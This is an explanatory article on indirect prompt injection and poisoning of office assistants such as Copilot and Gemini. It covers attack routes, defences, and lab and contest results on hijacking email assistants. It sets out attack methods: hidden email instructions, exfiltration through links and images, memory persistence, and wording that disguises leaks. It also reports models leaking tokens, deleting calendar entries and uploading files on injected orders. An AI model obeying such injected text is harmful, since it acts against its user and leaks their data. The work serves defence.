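# Poisoning and Hijacking of AI Assistants in Office Software as a Route to Breach

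## How an assistant inside office software reads, answers and acts

An embedded assistant is an AI model built into office software that can read a user's mail, files, chats or calendar and answer questions about them or act on them. Examples are Microsoft 365 Copilot in Outlook, Word and Teams, and Gemini in Google Workspace, the suite that includes Gmail, Docs and Calendar. Both run on large language models (LLMs), which take in text and generate a reply piece by piece.

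Anyone who knows a person's address can send them an email. An embedded assistant may read that email alongside the recipient's confidential files, using the recipient's own access rights. If the email can steer the assistant, the sender may obtain data, trigger an action that nobody in the organisation wanted, or give the recipient false advice, all without a stolen password or malware on the recipient's computer. Someone who can tamper with the model's training data, or with the notes and add-ons that an assistant loads with a request, has similar openings.

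### One request, from prompt to screen

A user might open Outlook and type "summarise my unread mail". According to the outline in Microsoft's technical documentation, Copilot receives the prompt from the app, adds material from the user's own data, sends the enlarged prompt to the language model, and returns the model's response to the app. Microsoft calls adding this material "grounding".

The model cannot open a mailbox by itself, so separate software fetches what it needs. In *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works*, the independent developer Andrew Connell calls this software the orchestrator and says it processes the prompt, determines what further information the answer needs, fetches it and passes it to the model. For unread mail, this is a simple lookup. A vaguer question, such as "what did we promise the supplier?", requires retrieval, which searches a store of documents and adds the best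 matches to the model's input before the model answers. This arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). According to Microsoft, the index behind Copilot finds documents both by exact words and by similarity of meaning. Systems of this kind usually measure similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means, so a search can return a document that contains none of the user's words.

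Microsoft says Copilot can draw on calendar events, emails, chats, documents and meetings. Copilot reaches these through Microsoft Graph, the common interface to an organisation's Microsoft 365 data. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365*, which describes a version that ran on the GPT-4 model, also lists the document open in Word, Bing search results, and outside systems the organisation has connected, such as Salesforce, SQL databases and local file shares.

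The orchestrator then combines everything into one text input. This includes the developer's instructions, which set the assistant's role and limits and which the user normally never sees. It also includes descriptions of the available tools, any notes the assistant keeps about its user, the conversation so far, the user's four-word request, and the unread emails. The software may label each part with its origin, but the labels are text too, and the model processes the whole input as a single sequence. The model has learned in training to give the developer's and user's words more weight than the contents of an email, but this tendency can fail.

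Next the model produces its output, which may be the finished summary or a tool call. A tool is a function the assistant can call, such as sending mail, creating a file or running code. To call one, the model writes a short structured request that names the tool and fills in the details. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input for another round. An older Microsoft diagram shows this process for a user who asks whether they have any work assigned to them. The Copilot service fetches the list of plug-ins available to that user (Polly, Adobe, Priority Matrix and Smartsheet), determines that the user wants a list of work items, picks the most relevant plug-in, queries it, and answers that two items are waiting in Priority Matrix. The user never mentioned Priority Matrix, so the software inferred the tool from the wording of the request. This is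 convenient, but it also means that someone who can change the text the model reads may be able to change which tool runs.

Last, the app displays the answer, often with formatting and links and sometimes with images. This step also affects security, because the user may click a link, and if the app loads an image from an outside server, it sends that server a request that can carry information.

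### The user's own permissions

Microsoft states that Copilot accesses only data that the individual user has permission to access. A junior employee therefore cannot use it to read the directors' files unless that employee already has access to them. Copilot also honours multifactor authentication and the organisation's rules about which devices may connect. These controls address the risk from curious or dishonest insiders.

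A permission check does not stop an outsider's text from reaching the assistant alongside confidential files. Suppose a finance manager has twelve unread messages: one from the payroll department with a salary file attached, one from a stranger, and ten routine ones. The manager may read all twelve, so all twelve pass the check, and the assistant may place them in the same input. The stranger has no right to see the salary file and does not need one, because the model then reads their text together with the file and may be able to send mail in the manager's name. The check worked correctly, but it only determines which documents the user may read, not whether text in one should influence what happens to another.

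### Indirect prompt injection

The stranger's method is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker places text in content the assistant will read, such as an email or document, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full description of the method in February 2023. The programmer Simon Willison had popularised the broader term "prompt injection" in September 2022, for text that overrides a developer's instructions. Earlier work mostly assumed that the person typing was the attacker. Greshake and colleagues instead examined hostile text that arrives through retrieval, from someone who has no direct contact with the system.

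People often confuse indirect prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get an answer the provider wanted to withhold by talking the model out of its content rules, for instance by inventing a scenario in which no rules apply. With indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. They may have asked for something ordinary, and the attacker gains the use of someone else's access. A model that refuses every request for dangerous information could still forward a contract to the wrong address, because forwarding a contract breaks no content rule.

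Greshake and colleagues described several ways to deliver the malicious text. An attacker can leave it on a web page for a search to pick up, or email it to an assistant that processes incoming mail. A user can also copy it from the attacker's website and paste it into a chat. To make detection harder, the attacker can hide the text in an image, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The researchers reported working attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion engines, and on synthetic applications they built on GPT-4. They mentioned Microsoft 365 Copilot only as one of the integrations that companies were then announcing.

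Researchers have compared a model processing untrusted retrieved text to a computer running a program from an unknown source. The comparison describes the danger well, but unlike a computer, which executes a valid instruction every time, a model may follow an injected instruction in some attempts and ignore it in others. This is why measured success rates are important in this field.

### Where an attacker can write

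An attacker can corrupt more than the text of an email, because the model's behaviour also depends on its training and on any notes, settings and add-ons the assistant loads. Poisoning means planting false or hostile material in training data, retrieval sources or memory to change later answers or actions. These routes differ a good deal in who can use them and how far the damage spreads.

| Place | Who can write there | How long the change lasts | Whom it reaches |
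|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Authors of public text that the developer collects; data suppliers; the developer's own staff | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Potentially every user of that model |
| Retrieval sources | Anyone who can email the user, share a file with them or publish a page that a search returns; colleagues with editing rights | While the item stays in the store and searches still return it | One person for an email; a team or company for a shared file; anyone whose search finds a web page |
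| Memory, settings and add-ons | The user; the assistant, where it saves its own notes; administrators; publishers of add-ons | Until someone removes or corrects it | One person for memory; everyone who installs it for an add-on |

Poisoning the training data would have the widest reach, but that data is probably the hardest for an attacker to access. An attacker who succeeded could install a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Emailing a Copilot customer would not achieve this. According to Practical 365, Microsoft grounds the model in retrieved documents instead of training it further on each customer's files, because such training is expensive and might not respect permissions. A hostile email can therefore change what the model reads but not the model itself. Greshake and colleagues write that prompt injection takes less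 technical skill than a backdoor attack, costs less to run, and requires almost no control over the model.

A poisoned retrieval source can mislead an assistant without containing an instruction. For example, a document that gives the wrong bank details for a supplier could mislead an assistant that is doing exactly what its user asked. Filters that search for commands would miss the document because it contains none.

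An assistant's memory, the notes it keeps about its user and loads into later conversations, can turn a brief attack into a lasting one. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an injection could copy itself into memory and so persist across sessions, and noted that ChatGPT's plug-ins could already save a conversation together with the documents retrieved during it. If the injection arrived in an email, the note it left could still load the following week, even if the user deleted the email the same afternoon. Anyone investigating such an attack therefore has to check both the retrieval source and the memory.

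### What counts as a breach

Here, "breach" means an outcome with a victim and a loss of control: data leaves the organisation for a place the attacker can read (exfiltration), the assistant takes an action its user did not authorise, or a person relies on the assistant's words and gives an attacker access or money. A planted sentence that only makes the assistant give a silly answer is a nuisance and does not count as a breach.

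Greshake and colleagues give a broader list of threats, which includes theft of personal data and credentials, fraud, intrusion into connected systems, malware, manipulated content and denial of service. Most of these fit the outcomes above. An injection that spreads between mailboxes, because the assistant both reads and sends email, is a chain of unauthorised actions. A slanted summary counts if it leads someone to pay a false invoice, and otherwise belongs to the study of misinformation. Denial of service, which only makes the assistant useless, falls outside these outcomes.

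Deception is the hardest of these outcomes to judge because a person takes the final step, but it still belongs on the list. People have learned to be somewhat suspicious of unexpected emails, and Greshake and colleagues worried that they would trust a claim more when their own software presented it than when it arrived in such an email.

### How widely people use these assistants

On 29 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) told investors that it had more than 30 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI success is more about getting intense…* put the number at 15 million in January and over 20 million by the end of April. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) calculated that 30 million is roughly 7% of Microsoft's commercial Microsoft 365 users, and added that many customers pay 20% to 40% below the list price.

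Paid seats can go unused, but Microsoft also said that average weekly engagement was on par with Outlook and Teams. The large buyers it named included NHS England, which is rolling Copilot out to 505,000 clinicians and staff, and the accountancy firm KPMG, with more than 276,000. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on 28 October that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, but he did not give the number of users alongside those rates (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

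Google's figures show the reach of its products more than the use of its assistant in office software. Google announced new Gemini features on 8 January, according to Munis (2026), in *Google takes first steps toward an AI product that can actually tackle your email inbox*, and said then that Gmail had 3 billion users. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced free AI summaries of long email threads for everyone, starting in the United States and in English, but limited questions about the whole inbox to paying subscribers. An unknown fraction of the 3 billion therefore have an assistant reading their email. In July Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 use Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for building and running business agents. He described Gemini as deeply integrated into Workspace but did not say how many people use it there.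 In October he claimed a billion users for the Gemini app, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, but that app is the standalone assistant.

The assistants can also do more than before. In June 2026 Microsoft made Copilot Cowork, which completes multi-step tasks, generally available, and in the same quarter it introduced Autopilots, agents that work for long periods on their own. An assistant that only summarises can leak information or mislead the user, but an attacker who injects an instruction can do more with one that sends, files and schedules without waiting for approval, and the user has fewer chances to notice.

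### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied in theory whether a model that reads instructions and data as one text can be made to keep them apart at all. Such work can show that a weakness is built into a design, but not how often an attacker would succeed against a particular product.

Researchers run laboratory tests and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. This rate depends heavily on the set-up. Testing a bare model may exaggerate the danger, because commercial products add filters and permission checks. Tests may understate the danger if they use only a handful of fixed injections, because a real attacker can keep trying. Results also become outdated, and the GPT-4 that Greshake and colleagues attacked is several generations old.

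Reports of product flaws come closer to practice because they concern products that customers use. A researcher finds a way through a product's defences, tells the vendor, and usually publishes after a fix. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2025, is a well-known example. Many such flaws receive a public identifier, called a CVE, and a severity score from 0 to 10, called a CVSS score. One working attack shows that the controls failed on that date, but it is little evidence of how many other ways through exist, and no evidence of whether criminals found it first.

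Only attacks observed outside the laboratory can settle that last point, and the record of them is probably incomplete. Victims may not notice that an assistant leaked a file, particularly in a zero-click attack, which needs no click or approval beyond ordinary use of the assistant. Companies that do notice have reasons not to disclose it, so a short list of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare.

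Tests of a defence, such as a filter that tries to recognise injected instructions, measure how much it lowers the attack success rate and how much useful work it blocks. The most informative results come from adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted to get past that specific defence, because a filter that stops every injection in an old collection may stop far fewer written by someone who has studied it.

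## Theoretical arguments that content can take command of an assistant

The model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) and predicts the next token from all of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, writes that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

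People use an assistant because it follows instructions in ordinary language, and anyone who sends an email can put such instructions in it. Once the email is in the model's input, only the model's training determines whether it follows them, and some wording may overcome that training. This kind of hijacking does not depend on a programming mistake in Copilot or Gemini, so a vendor cannot patch it away while the same model both reads the email and chooses the next action.

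This argument can be overstated, since training does give the user's words some priority. Experiments are needed to establish how models tell one speaker from another, and researchers have studied this in work on "role confusion". The theoretical claim is only that no component of the model guarantees that it will ignore every hostile sentence.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

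Security engineers have met a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website builds a query by inserting a visitor's input directly into a command, such as "find the customer whose name is …". A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, and may be able to read or alter every record.

Parameterised queries fixed this. The program sends the database a command with a gap and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for that gap. The database engine has already parsed the command, so it cannot interpret the value as part of the command, whatever the value contains. David C describes the same idea in hardware, where some ARM processors tag memory by purpose and enforce the separation.

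A language model has no separate slot for data. To summarise an email, it has to process the email's meaning, and it does so with the same machinery that processes the user's request. Developers can put markers around the email, train the model to give marked text less weight, or scan the email with a detector first. David C objects that all of these impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that does not contain one. He still thinks markers and training are worth having, because they make attacks harder.

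The nearest counterpart to a parameterised query is outside the model. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a pattern, proposed by Willison, in which one model has the tools but never sees untrusted text, while a second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The separation is real because ordinary software maintains it. However, the model with the tools cannot read an untrusted email, which is a problem if the user's request was "do what the supplier asks in this message".

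Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) agree in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that the two share this cause, but they list differences that matter for defence. A successful SQL injection does the same thing every time and usually damages one database, whereas a prompt injection is less predictable and its damage depends on what the application is allowed to do. An assistant that can send mail and edit files therefore exposes far more than a customer database.

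David C, a well-placed engineer, judges that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated", though he hedges this with "very possible" and "a good chance". Nobody has proved that a model can't have a dependable internal boundary. He can say with confidence that today's models lack one, and he fears a repeat of the years around 2010, when SQL injection attacks peaked because so many websites had adopted databases without protecting them.

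### The confused deputy

David C would rather engineers think of an older problem, the confused deputy. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

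The user had no right to write to the billing file but did not need one, because the compiler had its own. Hardy attributes this to the compiler holding authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, with no way to state which it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Under that system, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

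In the example of the finance manager whose inbox holds a salary file and a stranger's email, the assistant is the deputy. It holds the manager's authority, and the email corresponds to the file name. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same point for companies that deploy agents, arguing that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions anyone authorised, so security teams must verify on whose behalf the agent acts.

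That is harder to verify for an assistant than for a compiler. Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. In an assistant, a single run of predictions produces the tool call, and both the manager's request and the stranger's email may have influenced it. No line of the program separates the work done for one from the work done for the other. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what a confused one can do. He quotes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes a party's text drops to that party's privileges. An assistant that had just read the stranger's email would then lose access to the salary file and the ability to send mail as the manager. He suggests that if an organisation cannot tolerate the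 remaining risk, the task may be a poor one for a language model.

Aim Labs, the research group that found EchoLeak, proposed another name for this problem, "LLM scope violation". Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, defines it as a situation in which an attacker's instructions, arriving in untrusted input, make the model draw on trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. An email from outside the organisation is "underprivileged", in his terms, and should have no influence over data from inside. He compares the violation to a program with few rights that reaches protected resources by running a program with many, which is the same problem Hardy described.

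Willison (2025) saw no new pattern and no need for a term, since the trouble has always been that models cannot take account of where a token came from. He seems to be right about the mechanism. Ravia defends the term on practical grounds. Engineers could build a specific guard against stack overflows once they distinguished them from other memory errors, and he hopes for the same here. Aim Labs has developed such a guard, so it has an interest in the label. A scope check would look for outside text steering the use of inside data, and would not have to decide whether the text sounds hostile. The condition "without the user's explicit consent" is harder to check. If the manager asks the assistant to send a supplier the figures the supplier requested, the supplier's email properly determines which internal figures the assistant fetches. Software would have to infer what the manager meant to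 distinguish this from an attack.

### What an attacker needs for theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, avoids the question of intent by asking what the system is able to do. He names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

An assistant with access to a mailbox meets the first two conditions as soon as someone switches it on, because the mailbox holds the user's confidential correspondence and accepts mail from strangers. The third condition, a way to send data out, is easy to overlook. Email is an obvious route, but Willison also counts the images and links in a displayed answer, because their addresses can carry stolen text. He notes that vendors have responded to most reported attacks by closing the particular route used. This stops the demonstrated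 theft but leaves the model as vulnerable to injected instructions as before.

He addresses the warning mainly to people who connect tools themselves, for example through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools and data sources to a model. Each tool may look harmless when its publisher reviews it alone. One reads private files, another fetches web pages, and a third posts messages. A user who installs all three combines these capabilities without any vendor having approved the combination.

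The three conditions cover theft but not an assistant that deletes files or accepts a fraudulent invoice. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third condition. It recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session: (A) it processes untrustworthy inputs, (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data, (C) it changes state or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

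Meta gives the example of an imaginary "Email-Bot" that an attacker instructs, through a spam message, to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them. Without A, the bot reads mail only from trusted senders. Without B, it runs in a test environment with nothing worth stealing. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or must wait for the user to check each draft. Most office workers would accept only the last option, because an email assistant is of little use if it ignores strangers or has no access to the inbox. Security then depends largely on the person who approves the drafts, and Meta lists a user blindly confirming a warning among the ways a compliant design can fail.

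Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because "changing state" covers the harms his own formula missed. He later added to the post an objection that Meta's diagram marked the pairing of A and C as safe, yet an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. An assistant with no access to confidential files could still cancel a day of meetings. Meta claims less in its text than in the diagram, presenting the rule as a way to avoid the most severe consequences and saying that it does not deal with lesser ones, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. The supplier document with false bank details therefore falls outside the rule, although the company could lose a large sum.

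### A rule for information flow

Both checklists treat a whole session as one unit. Computer scientists can instead label each piece of data, a method that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces to work by Denning in 1976. The label has two parts, which *Language-Based Agent Control* describes as who may observe the data (secrecy, or "confidentiality" in the literature) and what sources influenced it (trust, or "integrity").

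Write C(x) for the secrecy of an item x and I(x) for its trust. If x and y both influence an output z, then in the simplest case, where each scale runs from low to high,

C(z) = max(C(x), C(y)) and I(z) = min(I(x), I(y)).

The output takes the secrecy level of its most secret source and the trust level of its least trustworthy one. *SPA* (2026), which describes a system that checks an agent's plan before running it, generalizes this rule to labels that do not fall on a single scale. Two levels of secrecy and two of trust give four possible labels, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) ranks "untrusted and secret" as the most restricted.

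That is where the finance manager's assistant arrives:

| Item | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger's email | Low | Low |
| Salary file from payroll | High | High |
| Anything the model writes after reading both | High | Low |

A security policy can now restrict the assistant's output without evaluating the email's content. The output is secret, so it may not go to anyone who isn't entitled to see the salary file. It is also untrusted, so it may not trigger an action that requires the manager's authority, such as a payment. *RTBAS* (2025) states the general principle that information may flow only to a category at least as restrictive as its source. The guarantee holds even if the model follows the stranger's injected text completely, because software outside the model blocks the result.

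The rule is strict because nobody can see which parts of the input influenced which parts of the output, so it is safest to assume that all of the input influenced all of the output. If one of twelve emails comes from a stranger, the entire summary becomes less trusted, and an assistant that has read the morning's mail may do very little for the rest of the session unless the manager approves each step. Finer tracking or a fresh session for each task would help, but either makes the system more complex. Someone also has to assign the labels. *RTBAS* calls this an open problem and expects the burden to fall on developers. A document that a colleague wrote and an outside contractor then edited has no obvious label, and if the software marks it as trusted, a false sentence in it passes every check.

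Information can also escape without anyone copying it. Suppose the stranger's email asks the assistant to accept a meeting invitation only if the finance director earns above a certain sum. The acceptance is a stock phrase, but it tells the stranger that the director's salary is above that sum. A system that labels only copied or derived text would let it through. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticizes *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* on this point, because its secrecy guarantee ignores leaks through the choice of action. It argues that such a guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they are in a language model. *The LLMbda Calculus* offers a stronger guarantee, which is probabilistic because the model's output is partly random. Several groups have built systems that enforce rules of this type, but testing is needed to show how much useful work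 the assistant can still do under them.

### Repeated attempts

Where no such rule applies, everything depends on how often the model follows an injected instruction, and a low rate is less comforting than it looks. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

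1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a p = 0.5% chance of success and the attacker makes n = 200 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is (0.995)^200, or about 0.37, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. After 600 attempts it is 95%. Email costs almost nothing to send, so this many attempts is realistic. The same arithmetic explains why Willison gives a failing grade to a product that claims to catch 95% of attacks. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the product, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will.

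Independence is a strong assumption, though. An attacker who sends the same email 200 times to the same assistant may get the same result every time. In the extreme case, one wording in 200 always works and the rest never do, so an attacker who picks one at random and keeps resending it has a 0.5% chance of success, however many times they send it. Differences between assistants also lower the chance that repeated attempts succeed. If half of all assistants are immune and each attempt on the other half works 1% of the time, the average success rate is still 0.5%, but 200 attempts on a randomly chosen assistant have about a 43% chance of succeeding at least once.

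Other dependencies favour the attacker, who can change the wording after each failure so that p rises with further attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reports that attacks which adjusted in this way got past most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, according to Willison's summary. Brodt and colleagues cite Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024 someone persuaded it to hand over $47,000 on attempt 482. That person was talking to the agent directly, so the case is of limited relevance to attacks by email, but it shows that a long run of failed attempts can be poor evidence that an agent is safe.

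Defenders can also learn from failed attempts. David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and that failed tool calls may reveal the early tries. An organisation that notices the tenth odd request and blocks the sender limits n, the number of attempts, to ten. An attacker who rehearses on their own copy of the product avoids this, because the victim's logs then record only the finished version. An email that the assistant never retrieves should not count towards n, because it never reaches the model.

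### From entry to damage

An injection that works has still only changed what the model does next. Brodt and colleagues, writing in early 2026, set out the steps that may follow in a "promptware kill chain". Promptware is their word for prompts that behave like malware, and "kill chain" is an established term in computer security for the sequence of stages in an attack. Applied to an office assistant, their seven stages look like this:

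| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The hostile text enters the model's input |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past a rule or a trained refusal |
| Reconnaissance | The model lists the files and tools within its reach |
| Persistence | The text waits in a mailbox or shared file, or the assistant saves it to memory |
| Command and control | The assistant fetches new instructions from the attacker |
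| Lateral movement | The assistant passes the text on to other users, agents or applications |
| Actions on objective | Data leaves, money moves, or a message deceives someone |

Brodt and colleagues offer the chain as an aid to thinking, "not a rigid taxonomy", and attackers may skip or merge stages. They ran no experiments. The second stage, which they equate with jailbreaking, fits office software badly because the confused deputy already holds the privileges it misuses. They concede that entry alone may be enough when the attacker asks for something the model would do anyway, and forwarding a file is such a request.

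Brodt and colleagues also use the chain to argue that attacks are growing more elaborate. Their table covers 36 incidents and studies between February 2023 and January 2026. None of the three from 2023 reached four stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then did. None went beyond five. (That makes 22 with four or more, while the abstract gives at least 21 and the introduction at least 15.) The trend is weak evidence that criminals' attacks are growing more elaborate, because the paper covers prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, and researchers have reason to publish something more ambitious than the last demonstration. The counting is also generous. EchoLeak is counted as reaching four stages partly because a hostile email that sits in a mailbox is treated as persistence, which would apply to almost any email attack on an assistant that searches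 old mail.

The chain helps defenders by separating questions that are grouped together under the phrase "prompt injection", though it adds nothing to the case that injection is possible. Remote control, for example, needs both a lasting foothold and a connection to the internet, so an administrator who removes either prevents it, even if the first injection succeeded. Brodt and colleagues also sorted published defences by stage and found that most of the effort had gone into the first two stages. They found three defences for lateral movement and none for reconnaissance.

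### Possibility and frequency

These arguments show that an email can take command of an assistant, but they do not give a value for p. The 0.5% in the calculation is an assumption. If p were 0.005%, the same 200 emails would have a 1% chance of success, and at 5% they would be almost certain to succeed. An organisation would have to measure p to know which of these values is closest to its own.

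## Laboratory tests of instructions hidden in emails and documents

Researchers measure how often an injection works by testing it in a simulated office. They fill a mailbox or workspace with invented emails and files, hide an attacker's instruction in one of them, and give the model a legitimate request, such as summarizing the latest mail. The tools are dummies, so the email tool only records the recipient and the text. The researchers choose in advance an attack goal that a program can check, such as getting the model to call the email tool with the attacker's address.

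A careful test also includes a clean run, in which the assistant gets the same request without the planted instruction. A secret leaked in the clean run shows a fault in the assistant, but the injection did not cause the leak. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if the assistant leaks the secret in the poisoned run but not in the clean run.

AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was the template for these tests. It combines a small set of attack wordings with many scenarios to make 629 test cases. Newer models resist most of the attacks in such collections, and *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack success rate of at most 0.2% against GPT-5 on tests of this kind. The weakness of these tests is their fixed wording, because a model can learn to recognise a few stock phrases.

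### A public contest against an email assistant

Abdelnabi and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, invited the public to write the attacks. In two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people sent 461,640 emails, 208,095 of them distinct. The organisers gave larger cash prizes for harder levels and earlier solutions.

Contestants wrote the subject and body of an email to an imaginary user, whose assistant could read and send mail. On the simplest level, the user asked for a summary of two emails, one of them the contestant's. Another level used ten emails. On the remaining levels, the user asked about a named project or the quarterly budget, and a search picked the ten most relevant messages, so the contestant had to write something the search would return. On the budget level, the contestant also had to steal data by getting the assistant to send out a profit forecast from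 another email. On the other levels, the assistant only had to send a set word to a set address.

To win, a contestant had to send an email that reached the model, got past the defence, and made the model call the mail tool with the right recipient and content. Contestants never saw the assistant's reply, but they learned which steps each attempt had passed, and failed attempts carried no penalty.

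The organisers set four defences against them, singly and then all together:

- Spotlighting marks the emails with unusual characters and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text.
- Prompt Shield is Microsoft's injection classifier, a production system.
- An LLM judge is a language model with the sole job of deciding whether an email contains an injection.
- TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, because a hijacked model tends to drift towards a new task.

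Contestants knew which defence they faced and roughly how it worked, so their attacks were adaptive. The models were Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024 and now old.

About 371,000 emails arrived in the main phase, and some 362,000 of them reached the model. Their fate depended on whether a detector flagged them:

| Step | Emails no detector flagged | Emails a detector flagged |
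|---|---|---|
| Reached the model | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Model called the mail tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Right recipient | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Right content | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only 3,000 submissions, or 0.8% of the total, won (bottom of the unflagged column). The detectors stopped about seven times as many submissions that would otherwise have worked.

Flagged emails triggered the tool more often than unflagged ones (19% against 4%). Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, since text forceful enough to control the model is also easier to detect. That is plausible, but other differences between the two groups may also contribute to the gap. Some contestants sent harmless emails to see how a detector would react. The unflagged group also includes every email sent against spotlighting alone, a defence that flags nothing and left Phi-3 almost unable to use the tool when it had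 ten emails to read.

The 0.8% figure also depends on how contestants spent their time. A team might fail 500 times on one level, then reuse the winning email elsewhere. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also counted the share of teams that eventually solved a level, and how many attempts they needed:

| Defence | Teams that stole the profit forecast from GPT-4o-mini | Average attempts before a team's first success, all levels |
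|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 |
| All together | 17% | not reported |

The attempts column leaves out teams that gave up, and the numbers behind each average vary greatly. Still, a determined team had a fair chance of getting past any one of these defences.

GPT-4o-mini was hardest to hijack when it had only two emails to read and the attacker's came last. It was easier to hijack with ten emails, and the longer input seems to have weakened the effect of its training to put its user first. Real assistants often read far more than ten messages at a time.

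For the follow-up phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. No email then got past the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini. The organisers changed so much at once that it is impossible to tell which change stopped the attacks, and this phase used only the levels that involved neither a search nor a theft. At the main phase's settings, the full set also wrongly flagged 10% of 1,000 real emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose mail became public.

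### Old emails, newer models

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the collected attacks on models that were not part of the contest. GPT-4o made the unauthorised call in 58% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 47%, and GPT-5 with high reasoning in about 23%. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, made it in 32%, compared with under 5% on tests that use stock attack wordings. These much higher rates are not directly comparable with the contest's 0.8%, because the replay counted any unauthorised tool call, whether or not the attack would have evaded a detector.

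When their stated goal was changed, the attacks also got GPT-4o to delete calendar entries (45%) and upload files to an outside server (28%). So the attacks are probably not limited to email, even though the contest's only task was to send one.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a catalogue of the contestants' methods. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's 2% rate is far lower than GPT-4o's 58%, but the two models faced different attacks, and nobody refined the failed ones, as a real attacker would.

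### The same request in different words

Many of the contest's attacks read like ordinary office mail. One successful email posed as a casual reminder from a colleague who needed a confirmation sent. Rahman and Kim tested wording more directly by keeping the attacker's goal fixed and changing only how the text presented it.

Rahman and Kim gave their agent a fake access token and told it to send the token only to one trusted address. The user asked for a summary of a web page, and the page contained text meant to get the token sent elsewhere. Ten blunt kinds of attack, including hidden text and appeals to urgency, produced no leaks from GPT-4o in 200 trials. When the researchers instead presented the leak as a routine technical step in the task, or made the destination look like the trusted one, GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of trials overall, with rates from 0% to 100% for individual versions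 of the attack.

GPT-4o-mini and four small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families leaked much more often after the rewording. The sixth model, Mistral 7B, had already leaked in 26% of the blunt trials, and its rate barely changed. All six models are old, and none would be a sensible choice for an office assistant now, so the percentages themselves are of little use for judging current products.

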